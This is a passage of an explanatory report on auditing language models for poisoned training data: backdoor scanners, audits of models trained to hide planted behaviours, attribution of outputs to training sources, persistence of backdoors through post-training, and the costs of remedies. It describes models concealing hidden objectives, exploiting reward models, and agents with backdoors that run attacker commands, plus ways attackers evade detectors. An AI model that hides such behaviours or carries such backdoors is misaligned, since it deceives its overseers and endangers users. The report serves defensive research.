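A vendor could also corrupt the examples of a single task so that, for example, the model mentions a certain country whenever it writes a short poem. The task itself sets off the behaviour, so there is no trigger phrase to reconstruct. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested the Microsoft scanner on 18 models poisoned this way, and it flagged none of them. It also missed two of four models that had a trigger phrase.

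Their own method compares the fine-tuned model with its base model in two stages. In the first, the base model writes up to 64 tokens in response to each of about 4,200 prompts, which cover 141 tasks. At every token, the program compares the two models' probabilities for the possible next tokens. It then selects the three tasks with the largest average difference.

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model, so a large difference alone is not grounds for suspicion. In the second stage, the base and fine-tuned models answer prompts from the three tasks, usually 90 times per task. The program flags the fine-tuned model if any word or short phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers but in none of the base model's. One model poisoned to mention Guatemala in its verses did so in 87% of them.

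Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each of the main test models on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed had hardly worked. Only 53 of the Llama models produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers, and the method identified the task for 45 of those. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because the same 60% threshold defines both a successful attack and a detection. An attack that made a model recommend one company's product in 40% of its answers would count as a failure here, but it could still be worth a lot to the company.

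The method flagged one of 30 clean models, and that model often used the words "make sure" when summarising dialogues. Limiting the second stage to three tasks keeps the number of false positives low. When the researchers checked all 141 tasks instead, they flagged 21 of the 30.

The auditor has to think of the poisoned task beforehand. When it was missing from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. The method also did worse when the clean data was more varied. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, it named the right task for eight when the clean examples covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when they covered 40 or 100, because other tasks took the top three places. An attacker can also spread the bias over several names for the same thing, so that no single name reaches 60%.

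| Method | What the auditor needs | Poisoned models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search in ToxScreen | Weights and the suspected behaviour | No triggers recovered | Not comparable, since it finds jailbreaks |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed phrase, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| Activation matching | Weights, and a clean model to train as a copy | Ranks prompts without giving a verdict | Ranks prompts without giving a verdict |
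| Localize-and-Detect | Answers and token probabilities from the model and its base model, and a list of tasks | 117 of 216 | 1 of 30 |

Localize-and-Detect needs the least access. Its first stage needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and comparing the models' internal states instead gave worse results. But the method requires the base model to still be available, which is a good reason for developers to keep old versions.

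### Lessons from the TrojAI programme

Much of the earlier research on detecting backdoors came from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Several teams built detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

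Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had other models for reference, but the oddities became too faint in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that causes it. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

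That seems to conflict with the failure of guided search in *ToxScreen*. A likely reason for the difference is that TrojAI covered many image and text classifiers, which choose among a small number of answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that trigger inversion can work on such models but works poorly with the huge vocabularies of language models. Reese and colleagues also found that a detector built for one kind of model often failed on another, and that adapting it took a lot of work.

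Detectors sometimes found triggers that nobody had planted. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much as they would a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". They are worth fixing, but finding one doesn't prove that a source was malicious.

The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The Microsoft paper, dated eleven days later, weakens this conclusion for fixed trigger phrases, since memorised text can narrow the search. It offers little against abstract triggers and includes no tests of them.

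### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers test how well auditors do in practice by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In March 2025, Anthropic published an audit of a model it had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring models used for reinforcement learning. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. Because the successful teams searched the data as well as testing the model, the result doesn't show that behavioural tests alone would have been enough.

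In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent questioned a model, with or without extra tools, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

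| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied openings for raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that helps the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
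| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They helped only when a second model supplied a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it seldom used the tools well. Some tools did harm by misleading the agent. For example, the models adjusted for honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

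One planted behaviour resembled a backdoor because the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, but when it had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. As with the Microsoft scanner, the condition came to light because the model reproduced something like its training data.

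The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% when the model had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. For that hardest group, most tools made the agent less successful than chat alone.

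These success rates don't measure false alarms. The agent always had to make ten guesses, so it would have reported ten problems in a clean model too.

Planted behaviours are also an imperfect substitute for real poisoning. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning leaves distinct traces in a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually. Half of the example conversations used to plant each behaviour demonstrated it, and 10% of the training examples were poisoned in most *ToxScreen* models. Poison planted on the web, by contrast, would make up only a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. But the *AuditBench* models are probably harder to audit than a poisoned model in one respect, because they were trained not to disclose their behaviours, and someone who only plants documents on the web cannot do that.

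### How much a clean result is worth

A clean result applies only to the behaviour and the kind of prompts that the auditor tested. As with a clean sample of documents, if the model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 varied prompts, the auditor can conclude only that the rate of harmful answers is probably below about 1 in 1,000 for prompts of the same kind. The auditor can't infer how the model responds to prompts with a trigger, because the sample didn't contain any.

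A trigger scan provides some evidence about those prompts, but how much depends on the types of backdoor it can find. Suppose 1% of models from some supplier have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoors with no false alarms. A clean scan then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.12%. If the 88% rate applies to only half of the types that attackers use, and the scanner misses the rest, the chance falls only to 0.56%. Nobody knows what proportion of the types attackers use can be detected, since almost all the tests so far have used backdoors that researchers made themselves.

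Attackers can also learn from published detectors. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so that close variants of the trigger no longer reveal it. This is easiest for someone who controls the training, but a vendor could attempt something similar by pairing close variants with ordinary answers in the data it supplies.

A clean result also applies only to the version of the model the auditor tested. A few dozen poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data can plant a backdoor, so even a small later update calls for another audit.

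## Tracing a bad behaviour to its source and removing it

When an audit finds something wrong, the developer should first reproduce it by recording the exact prompt, model version and sampling settings, then repeating the prompt often enough to measure how common the behaviour is. If a model recommends HP printers in 60 of 100 answers instead of the expected 50, chance could explain the difference, so it is too early to look for a cause.

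The developer can also limit the damage before knowing the cause, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands if an agent has started running strange ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes such checks as more practical than trying to guarantee clean training data. The developer then traces the behaviour to particular documents or sources, confirms that they caused it, removes their effect and tests again.

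### Matching the text

The simplest way to trace a model's answer is to look for its wording in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training.

The tool uses the sorted index of infini-gram, described earlier, to find the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer on a computer without graphics processors. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated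 the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer, and they did not test the tool on data known to be poisoned. A match is most informative when the wording is rare. If a backdoor produces random gibberish, the tool can't match the output to a document, but an auditor who knows the trigger can search for it and find every document containing it.

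Small changes in wording can hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming the variables and functions. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed item. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it trailed the rival by about 30 to 45 points on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked.

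Searching for similar meaning can overcome this problem. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) built CodeTracer to trace a programming assistant's unsafe code suggestions. A language model first summarises what makes a suggestion unsafe. CodeTracer then uses embeddings to pick the 500 most similar files in the fine-tuning data, and the language model checks each one for the same unsafe logic.

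In most tests, the researchers hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, while ten older methods missed between 17% and 100%. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer found, the backdoors worked at most 3% of the time.

In one test, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones. A developer can accept losing 40 files out of 80,000, but should not accuse the people who wrote them on this evidence alone. Gao and colleagues assume that users report problems honestly. Because someone could fabricate a report to get a clean source removed, they recommend that a person review each report. The method also needs the poisoned files to resemble the bad output, so it does not work for cases like the number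 sequences that passed on a preference for cats.

### Following the gradients

Influence functions can link texts that look nothing alike, because they estimate how training on a document changes the model. The basic formula is

influence of document *d* on output *o* ≈ *g*ₒ · *H*⁻¹ · *g*_d

The gradient *g*_d lists, for each parameter, how much the model's error on the document changes if that parameter increases slightly. The gradient *g*ₒ lists the same for the unwanted output. The Hessian, *H*, describes how these gradients change as the parameters move, and its inverse adjusts for some parameters moving more easily than others. The result estimates how much more likely the output would become if training gave the document slightly more weight.

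For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. If they leave it out, they calculate the score by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and the unwanted output has the gradient (3, −1). A document with the gradient (2, 0) scores 6, so training on it makes the output more likely, while one with the gradient (−1, 1) scores −4 and makes it less likely.

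These methods can fail badly on backdoors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on data that included known poison, then ranked the training examples by their estimated influence. The table shows the share of top-ranked examples that were poisoned in the backdoor test, as a range over the three models. In that test, 250 of 5,000 examples were poisoned, so a random ranking would score 5% on average. LESS is a gradient method for selecting fine-tuning data, and RepT is the researchers' own method.

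| Method | Harmful answers, top 10 | Harmful answers, top 250 | Backdoor, top 10 | Backdoor, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.1–3.5% | 10.0–23.1% | 0.7–5.3% | 4.2–5.8% |
| LESS | 90.4–97.8% | 24.0–29.2% | 5.6–24.2% | 4.9–7.7% |
| RepT | 99.3–100% | 96.6–99.2% | 100% | 99.7–99.9% |

Influence functions did no better than chance on the backdoor. Li and colleagues argue that one example's effect is spread too thinly over billions of parameters to stand out from the noise. RepT instead uses the model's internal representation of the text. It compares both the representation at the end of the prompt and how that representation would have to change to produce the start of the answer.

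RepT's near-perfect scores may partly reflect an easy test. The poisoned examples share a trigger, and a method that compares representations of prompts could group them by the trigger alone. A harder test would include harmless examples with the same trigger. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses such a dataset, with 500 harmful examples, 500 harmless ones that contain the trigger, and 4,000 clean ones.

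In other tests, harmless examples that resemble unsafe ones do make attribution methods less accurate. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into about 10,000 harmless conversations. Accuracy dropped substantially when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. No method was best on every task, and on some tasks a language model that simply classified the text did as well or better.

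Gradients are more useful when the cause and the effect have no words in common. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) compared the gradients of harmful answers from two such models with those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones. The AUC here is the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

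To save time, Reddy and colleagues left out *H* and used gradients from only the last four blocks. They processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Removing the 20% of examples most closely aligned with unsafe answers reduced the success of an automated jailbreak search by up to 22%. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has about 4,100 times as many documents, so processing it on the same hardware would take nearly six months, even at the same speed per document.

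### Scoring whole sources

The score for one document is noisy, but averaging the scores of all the documents from a source can cancel much of the noise. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and insecure examples score just enough higher to give the AUC of 0.604 found for Qwen. If a bad source supplies 100 examples, all of them insecure, its average score will exceed that of a clean source of the same size about 99.6% of the time. If only ten of the 100 are insecure, the chance is about 60%, no better than when comparing single examples.

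By this reasoning, grouping documents by source should work well on a vendor whose whole dataset is corrupt and poorly on a large site with a few planted comments. The reasoning also assumes that the errors in the documents' scores are independent. Documents from one source often share a style or subject, which could raise all their scores and make a clean source look corrupt. This reasoning is the main support for grouping, since none of the tests above compared rankings of whole sources with rankings of single documents.

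*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) traces a model's output to its training data. It adjusts one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, then compares how well the two copies predict the training data. A developer can make this comparison for a single document or any larger group, such as all the documents from one source. The results agreed strongly with those from models retrained from scratch.

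*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds tracing into training. The model learns to link its answers to tags that identify the responsible datasets. If a dataset turns out to be bad, the developer can make the model refuse to give answers linked to that dataset's tag, without retraining. But the developer has to set this up in advance, and the tags are learned predictions that could be wrong.

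### Confirming the cause by retraining

A high influence score is a good reason to investigate a source, but it doesn't prove that the source caused the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data. Different methods can also attribute the same behaviour to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

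The direct test is to train the model again without the suspected source and see whether the behaviour disappears. Doing this for every document would take far too much compute. Jiao and colleagues point out that even approximate versions of the test require hundreds of training runs. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checking the attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

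Testing whole sources takes fewer runs. If exactly one of 16 vendors is responsible, a developer can find it in four runs. The first run leaves out eight vendors to show which half includes the responsible one, and each later run splits the remaining vendors in half again.

The method can fail if several vendors are responsible. Suppose two vendors each supplied 300 documents with the same backdoor. Removing either vendor's documents still leaves 300, enough for a simple backdoor, so both vendors look innocent. Training on trusted data plus one vendor's documents at a time would reveal both.

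A backdoor's strength can also depend heavily on the random seed, as the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues showed, so its disappearance in a single run proves little. The developer should use several seeds and train a control model that leaves out a similar amount of data from a trusted source instead. Testing on a smaller model is cheaper but may miss the effect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, data that gave a 4-billion-parameter model a strong backdoor had much less effect on a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

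### When the corpus is unavailable

People outside the company that trained a model usually can't search its training data. They can try a membership test, which uses the model's behaviour to estimate whether a certain text was in the data. Most of these tests rely on the model predicting text it was trained on more confidently than other text. They also need the probability the model assigns to each token, which many online services don't provide.

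Early results were inflated. One widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, took its training texts from before 2017 and its unseen texts from after 2023, so a test could score well just by recognising newer text.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, removed such clues by matching seen and unseen texts on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. To check the match, they trained a classifier to separate the two groups by their words alone, and it did no better than chance. They then ran 18 membership tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the best test reached an average AUC of only 0.68.

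One of the two best tests, also among the simplest, compares the model's error on a text with how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink that text. Its AUC rose from 0.63 for the smallest model to 0.72 for the largest. It averaged 0.59 on pretraining data, which is where text planted on the web would end up. It did better on data from later training stages, mainly because some of that data was curated mathematics, which is easier to detect. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the seen and unseen texts, the AUCs of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

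An outsider should therefore not accuse a source on the basis of a membership test. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive text word for word, as Llama 3.1 did when it completed an RT article for DFRLab, that is much stronger evidence that the model trained on the text, but it does not show that the text caused a particular false answer.

### Whether post-training removes the problem

If later training on clean data overwrites the poison, a developer may not need these investigations. Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" to mean how well an attack survives further training, defences or a change of task.

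Zhang and colleagues provided the first test of persistence from pretraining in 2024. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% poisoned data, then applied clean fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. Three of four kinds of poisoning still had a measurable effect:

- The backdoor for gibberish still worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it also survived at a poison rate of 0.001%.
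- A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could reveal confidential instructions. It worked better in larger models.
- Planted beliefs about products and facts still biased the model's answers.

The backdoor for complying with harmful requests was the exception, since the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. The trigger still affected them, often making their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model might have given coherent harmful answers. The result conflicts with an earlier study, in which backdoors added during fine-tuning survived safety training.

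One likely reason for the exception is that safety training pairs many harmful requests with safe answers, which directly counteracts this backdoor. Nothing in ordinary post-training trains the model out of writing gibberish after a rare string.

In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extended the question to software agents. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after clean fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. With the rare-character trigger, the figures for the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Neither backdoor faded much after fine-tuning.

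Post-training made the backdoor usable. Its success rate was low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

Both studies used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and neither tried training aimed at a known trigger. But they show that a developer can't assume ordinary post-training will remove the effects of a corrupted pretraining corpus.

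### Comparing the remedies

The most dependable remedy is to retrain from a clean checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it trained on the bad source. If the developer removes all of the source's data from the rest of the run, the new model never learns from it. If the source supplied only fine-tuning data, the developer has to repeat only the post-training. If it supplied 250 documents scattered at random through pretraining, the first will typically appear after about 0.4% of the run, so the developer has to start almost from scratch.

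**Further clean training** takes much less compute and works best with examples that oppose the behaviour, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If the trigger is known, these could be normal answers to prompts that contain it. The developer then has to check that variants of the trigger no longer work, because training may suppress only the exact version in the examples.

**Unlearning** means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A common approach is to train the model to predict the unwanted text less well while preserving its performance on everything else. But developers can only target the documents that tracing has found, and a model that no longer repeats a text may still retain some of what it learned from it. CodeTracer's success isn't evidence that unlearning works, because Gao and colleagues tested removing data from the dataset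 instead.

**Dropping a separable part** is quick, but the developer has to design for it before training. A developer can remove one data owner's expert from FlexOlmo, or one of 20 voting models trained on separate shards. This removes everything that part learned from its source, good and bad, but not what the other parts learned from copies of the same text.

After any of these, the developer repeats the original prompts, adds new ones, and checks that the model hasn't lost useful abilities. The developer also needs to add the source to a blocklist, or the next crawl may collect the same pages.

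### Three cases

Suppose a developer has confirmed that a website caused one of three problems.

Retraining a large model to remove a biased claim about printers is hardly worth the cost. The developer can instead fine-tune the model on accurate comparisons from independent reviewers and leave the website out of the next model's corpus. Confirming that a small bias is gone may take several thousand prompts.

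If a backdoor makes an agent run commands, the developer should first restrict what the agent can do. If the poisoned data entered during fine-tuning, the developer should then repeat the fine-tuning from the clean pretrained model, which is usually affordable. If it entered during pretraining, training against the known trigger can serve as a stopgap, but the same attacker may have planted other triggers. In that case, the developer should not give an agent access to sensitive systems until the model has been retrained without the corrupted source.

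If the problem is illegal material, such as images of child abuse, staff should not reproduce the behaviour or copy the files. They should isolate the data, get legal advice, report the material to the authorities and use hash lists from authorised organisations to find other copies. Deleting the files does not change a model already trained on them. Unlearning or added refusals may stop the model from producing similar material, but to be sure its parameters don't depend on the files, the developer has to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on them or drop every part of the model that did.

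## What diversification and auditing cost at scale

Retraining a model without a corrupted source is the most dependable remedy and often the most expensive, so a developer has good reason to spend money on keeping bad data out. Doing so takes money and computing time, and it can cause other problems. Strict filters can make a model worse, and slow reviews delay its release. If a developer keeps a corpus secret to hide its filters from attackers, auditors cannot inspect it either.

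### Human review

If a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, reviewers have to read a random sample of about 1.2 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At one minute per document, that takes 20,000 hours, or ten people working full time for a year.

Private employers in the US paid an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). At that rate, the sample costs $938,000. Other rates give quite different totals. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in the UK who started at $15 an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that hires experts to grade AI output, claims to pay an average of $86 an hour.

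| Hourly rate | 1.2 million documents from the whole corpus | 12,000 documents from new sources |
|---|---|---|
| $15 (gig work) | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| $46.89 (average US private employer) | $938,000 | $9,400 |
| $86 (Mercor's experts) | $1,720,000 | $17,200 |

The middle rate includes benefits. The other two cover only what the worker receives, so a developer who hires through a platform would pay more. The $15 rate also leaves out training. The man spent 12 unpaid hours learning the job for every 36 paid ones, and a developer who paid for the unpaid hours too would spend $400,000 on the large sample.

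One minute is barely enough to skim the average web page in the Olmo 3 mix, which has about 1,400 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words. Reading it properly takes about four minutes, which would raise the middle estimate to about $3.8 million.

Hiring more people finishes the audit sooner but doesn't reduce its cost. Mercor says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, so it is possible to find 500 people to finish the job in a 40-hour week, though training them and settling their disagreements would add time. Reading only the new sources takes 200 hours, which is a good use of time if they are likely to contain the poisoned data.

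### Machine review

Reading a whole corpus by machine can cost less than paying people to read a small sample. The cost can be estimated from the training run behind FlexOlmo, the model with separate parts for separate data owners. Shi and colleagues trained its 7-billion-parameter public model on one trillion tokens in three days with 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs, a total of 36,864 GPU-hours.

Training takes about three times as much computing per token as reading, because it also involves working out how to adjust the parameters. A model of the same size could therefore read a trillion tokens in about 12,300 GPU-hours. A classifier with 100 million parameters, a seventieth of the size, would need about 176. Small models often use the hardware less efficiently, but even ten times that figure would be small compared with the GPU-hours needed for training.

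The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* links the rise to a surge in demand for AI models. Shorter rentals can cost much more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists a price of $5.97 for prepaid blocks from Amazon.

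A developer can also pay an AI company per token. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its three flagship models, and also publishes a rate of $0.05. Google Cloud charges $0.375 per million for Gemini 3.7 Flash for documents sent in batches, and $0.75 otherwise. The table gives the cost of reading one trillion tokens.

| Reader | Price used | Cost |
|---|---|---|
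| Classifier, 100 million parameters | $2.35–5.97 per GPU-hour | $410–1,050 |
| Open language model, 7 billion parameters | $2.35–5.97 per GPU-hour | $29,000–73,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.05–0.10 per million tokens | $50,000–100,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.375–0.75 per million tokens | $375,000–750,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $1–2 per million tokens | $1–2 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5–10 per million tokens | $5–10 million |

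These figures cover only the documents. At 1,400 tokens per document, sending a 200-token instruction with each one would add 14% to the cost. A five-token verdict would add about 2% at OpenAI's prices, but a model that reasons before it answers costs far more. Google bills reasoning as output, so 200 tokens of reasoning per document would add $536,000 at the ordinary rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google Cloud will double its ordinary rates for this model on 1 January 2027.

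The corpus of 100 million documents has about 140 billion tokens, so screening it with Luna would cost $7,000 at the lower rate. Having people check the flagged documents would cost more. A screen that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand produces 100,000 false alarms, which would take 1,667 hours to check and cost $78,000 at the average US rate. At 7.8%, the false-alarm rate of one language-model screen described earlier, checking the false alarms would cost $6.1 million.

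A more expensive model can save money if it raises fewer false alarms. Sol would cost $133,000 more than Luna to read this corpus, and each 0.1 percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds $78,000 in checking costs. Sol recovers its extra cost if its false-alarm rate is at least 0.17 points lower than Luna's.

Using Luna and Astra together is usually cheaper. If Luna sends Astra the 1% of documents that look most suspicious, Astra can read those for $7,000 to $14,000. Astra never reads the other 99%, so any poison that Luna misses stays in the corpus.

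### Voting and separate training

Dividing the data among several models can reduce total training time. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained image models on 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 categories. Sixteen models trained on separate shards took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one model trained on all the data.

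Running many models takes less time if each one is smaller. The computing a network needs grows with roughly the square of its width (the number of values in each layer), so the width can be divided by the square root of the number of models to keep the total about the same. Sixteen models at a quarter of the width should together need about as much computing per picture as one full-size model. In practice, some parts of the network didn't shrink as fast, and the sixteen models took 119.4 seconds to classify 50,000 pictures, compared with 14.8 seconds for the full-size model. With larger batches, the gap narrowed to 77.9 seconds against 13.6.

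The loss of accuracy was worse. The single model named the right category for 52.53% of pictures, three voting models for 35.92%, and sixteen for 18.29%. On an easier test, which counted an answer as correct if the right category was among 100 guesses, accuracy fell from 97.03% with the single model to 83.17% with sixteen.

Splitting the training data among sixteen models protected against some attacks but not others. Wang and Feizi added a backdoor trigger to 1,281 training pictures. When the trigger was a single black pixel, the split cut the attack's success rate from 67.36% to 0.35%. When it was a square of 16 by 16 pixels, the rate fell only from 99.49% to 99.00%. Each shard held about 80 poisoned pictures, which was evidently enough for the large trigger but not for the small one.

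A developer can estimate the loss in accuracy by training one model before building the whole system. A model trained on one shard, a sixteenth of the data, took about 0.2 hours and scored 10.93%, a pessimistic but useful guide to the 18.29% that all sixteen models reached together. If a single shard can't produce a decent model, the developer should use fewer shards.

The delay in answering is worse with language models because the shard models vote on every token. Ghitu and Wicker report that the tool-choosing assistant with 500 shards took 150 seconds per response on one GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the models in parallel could cut the wait to 0.3 seconds but would still use 500 times the computing. At $1 per GPU-hour, a million requests would cost about $42,000 instead of $83.

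Training only the last three layers of each model made responses about six times faster, because the models could share the other layers. It also reduced accuracy from 67% to 54% and lowered the number of changed examples that the median answer could withstand from 249 to 163. Ghitu and Wicker describe the delay in responding as an open challenge.

Once the separate models are distilled into one student, only the student has to run to answer a prompt. In the test where two sources taught a joke, Narang and colleagues found the joke in 301 of 320 answers from the student and 305 of 320 from its teachers. Suppose four teachers and a base model write answers to 40,000 prompts at 300 tokens each. That takes 60 million model evaluations, and training the student once on those answers takes the equivalent of about 36 million more. The student then saves four evaluations for every token it writes,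 so it makes up for the extra computation after about 80,000 answers of the same length.

Keeping FlexOlmo's parts separate can also lower performance, though it is hard to isolate by how much. In the four-source test described earlier, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, against 51.5 for an unrestricted model trained with twice as much computing. With equal computing, the unrestricted model could train on only half the data and did worse than FlexOlmo. The 3.7-point gap is therefore the loss from separation only for a developer who would otherwise pay for the extra computing.

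In a larger test, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a public model that had already trained on four trillion tokens. The expanded model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo 2 7B, which had the same starting point and training budget. It needed 2.5 times as much computing for every token it processed or generated, and this extra computing is required for as long as the model is in use.

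### What filters and caps do to quality

Filtering can improve a model even though it removes data. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney, Reif and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered text. Removing low-quality pages raised scores on standard tests but made toxic output more common. Removing toxic pages lowered scores and made toxic output less common. The best filter depends on the developer's goals, so a filter meant to remove poisoned data needs its own test for side effects.

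A cap on large sources removes good text along with bad, but the developer can make up much of the loss by repeating the remaining text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same data up to four times was almost as good as training on fresh data. If a cap removes 44% of a corpus, as in the earlier example, repeating the rest about 1.8 times restores the original amount of training. This also repeats any poisoned documents that remain, so 200 of them would appear about 360 times, which might be enough to plant a backdoor even if 200 appearances were not.

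A crude filter can wrongly reject text written in a minority dialect. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge et al. (2021) examined C4, a widely used web corpus whose makers had discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. This filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% in White-aligned English. A screen for poisoned documents could do similar damage if its designers tuned it only on standard English. Reporting false alarms separately for each dialect would reveal this, provided the corpus contains enough examples of each.

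Caps do more harm in smaller languages because those languages have fewer sources. Suppose 300 independent websites hold almost all the text in some language, with 10,000 documents each. A limit of 250 documents per site, which might be acceptable for English, would leave 75,000 of the three million documents. Blocklists can also affect some languages more than others, as the list of suspected Pravda domains did with Ukrainian and Slovak pages.

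Excluding sites that anyone can edit would hurt many smaller languages more than English. Wikipedia is a tiny part of an English corpus, but in many smaller languages it is one of the few large collections of edited text. A developer could keep those editions and compare successive snapshots, which is inexpensive and loses only recent edits.

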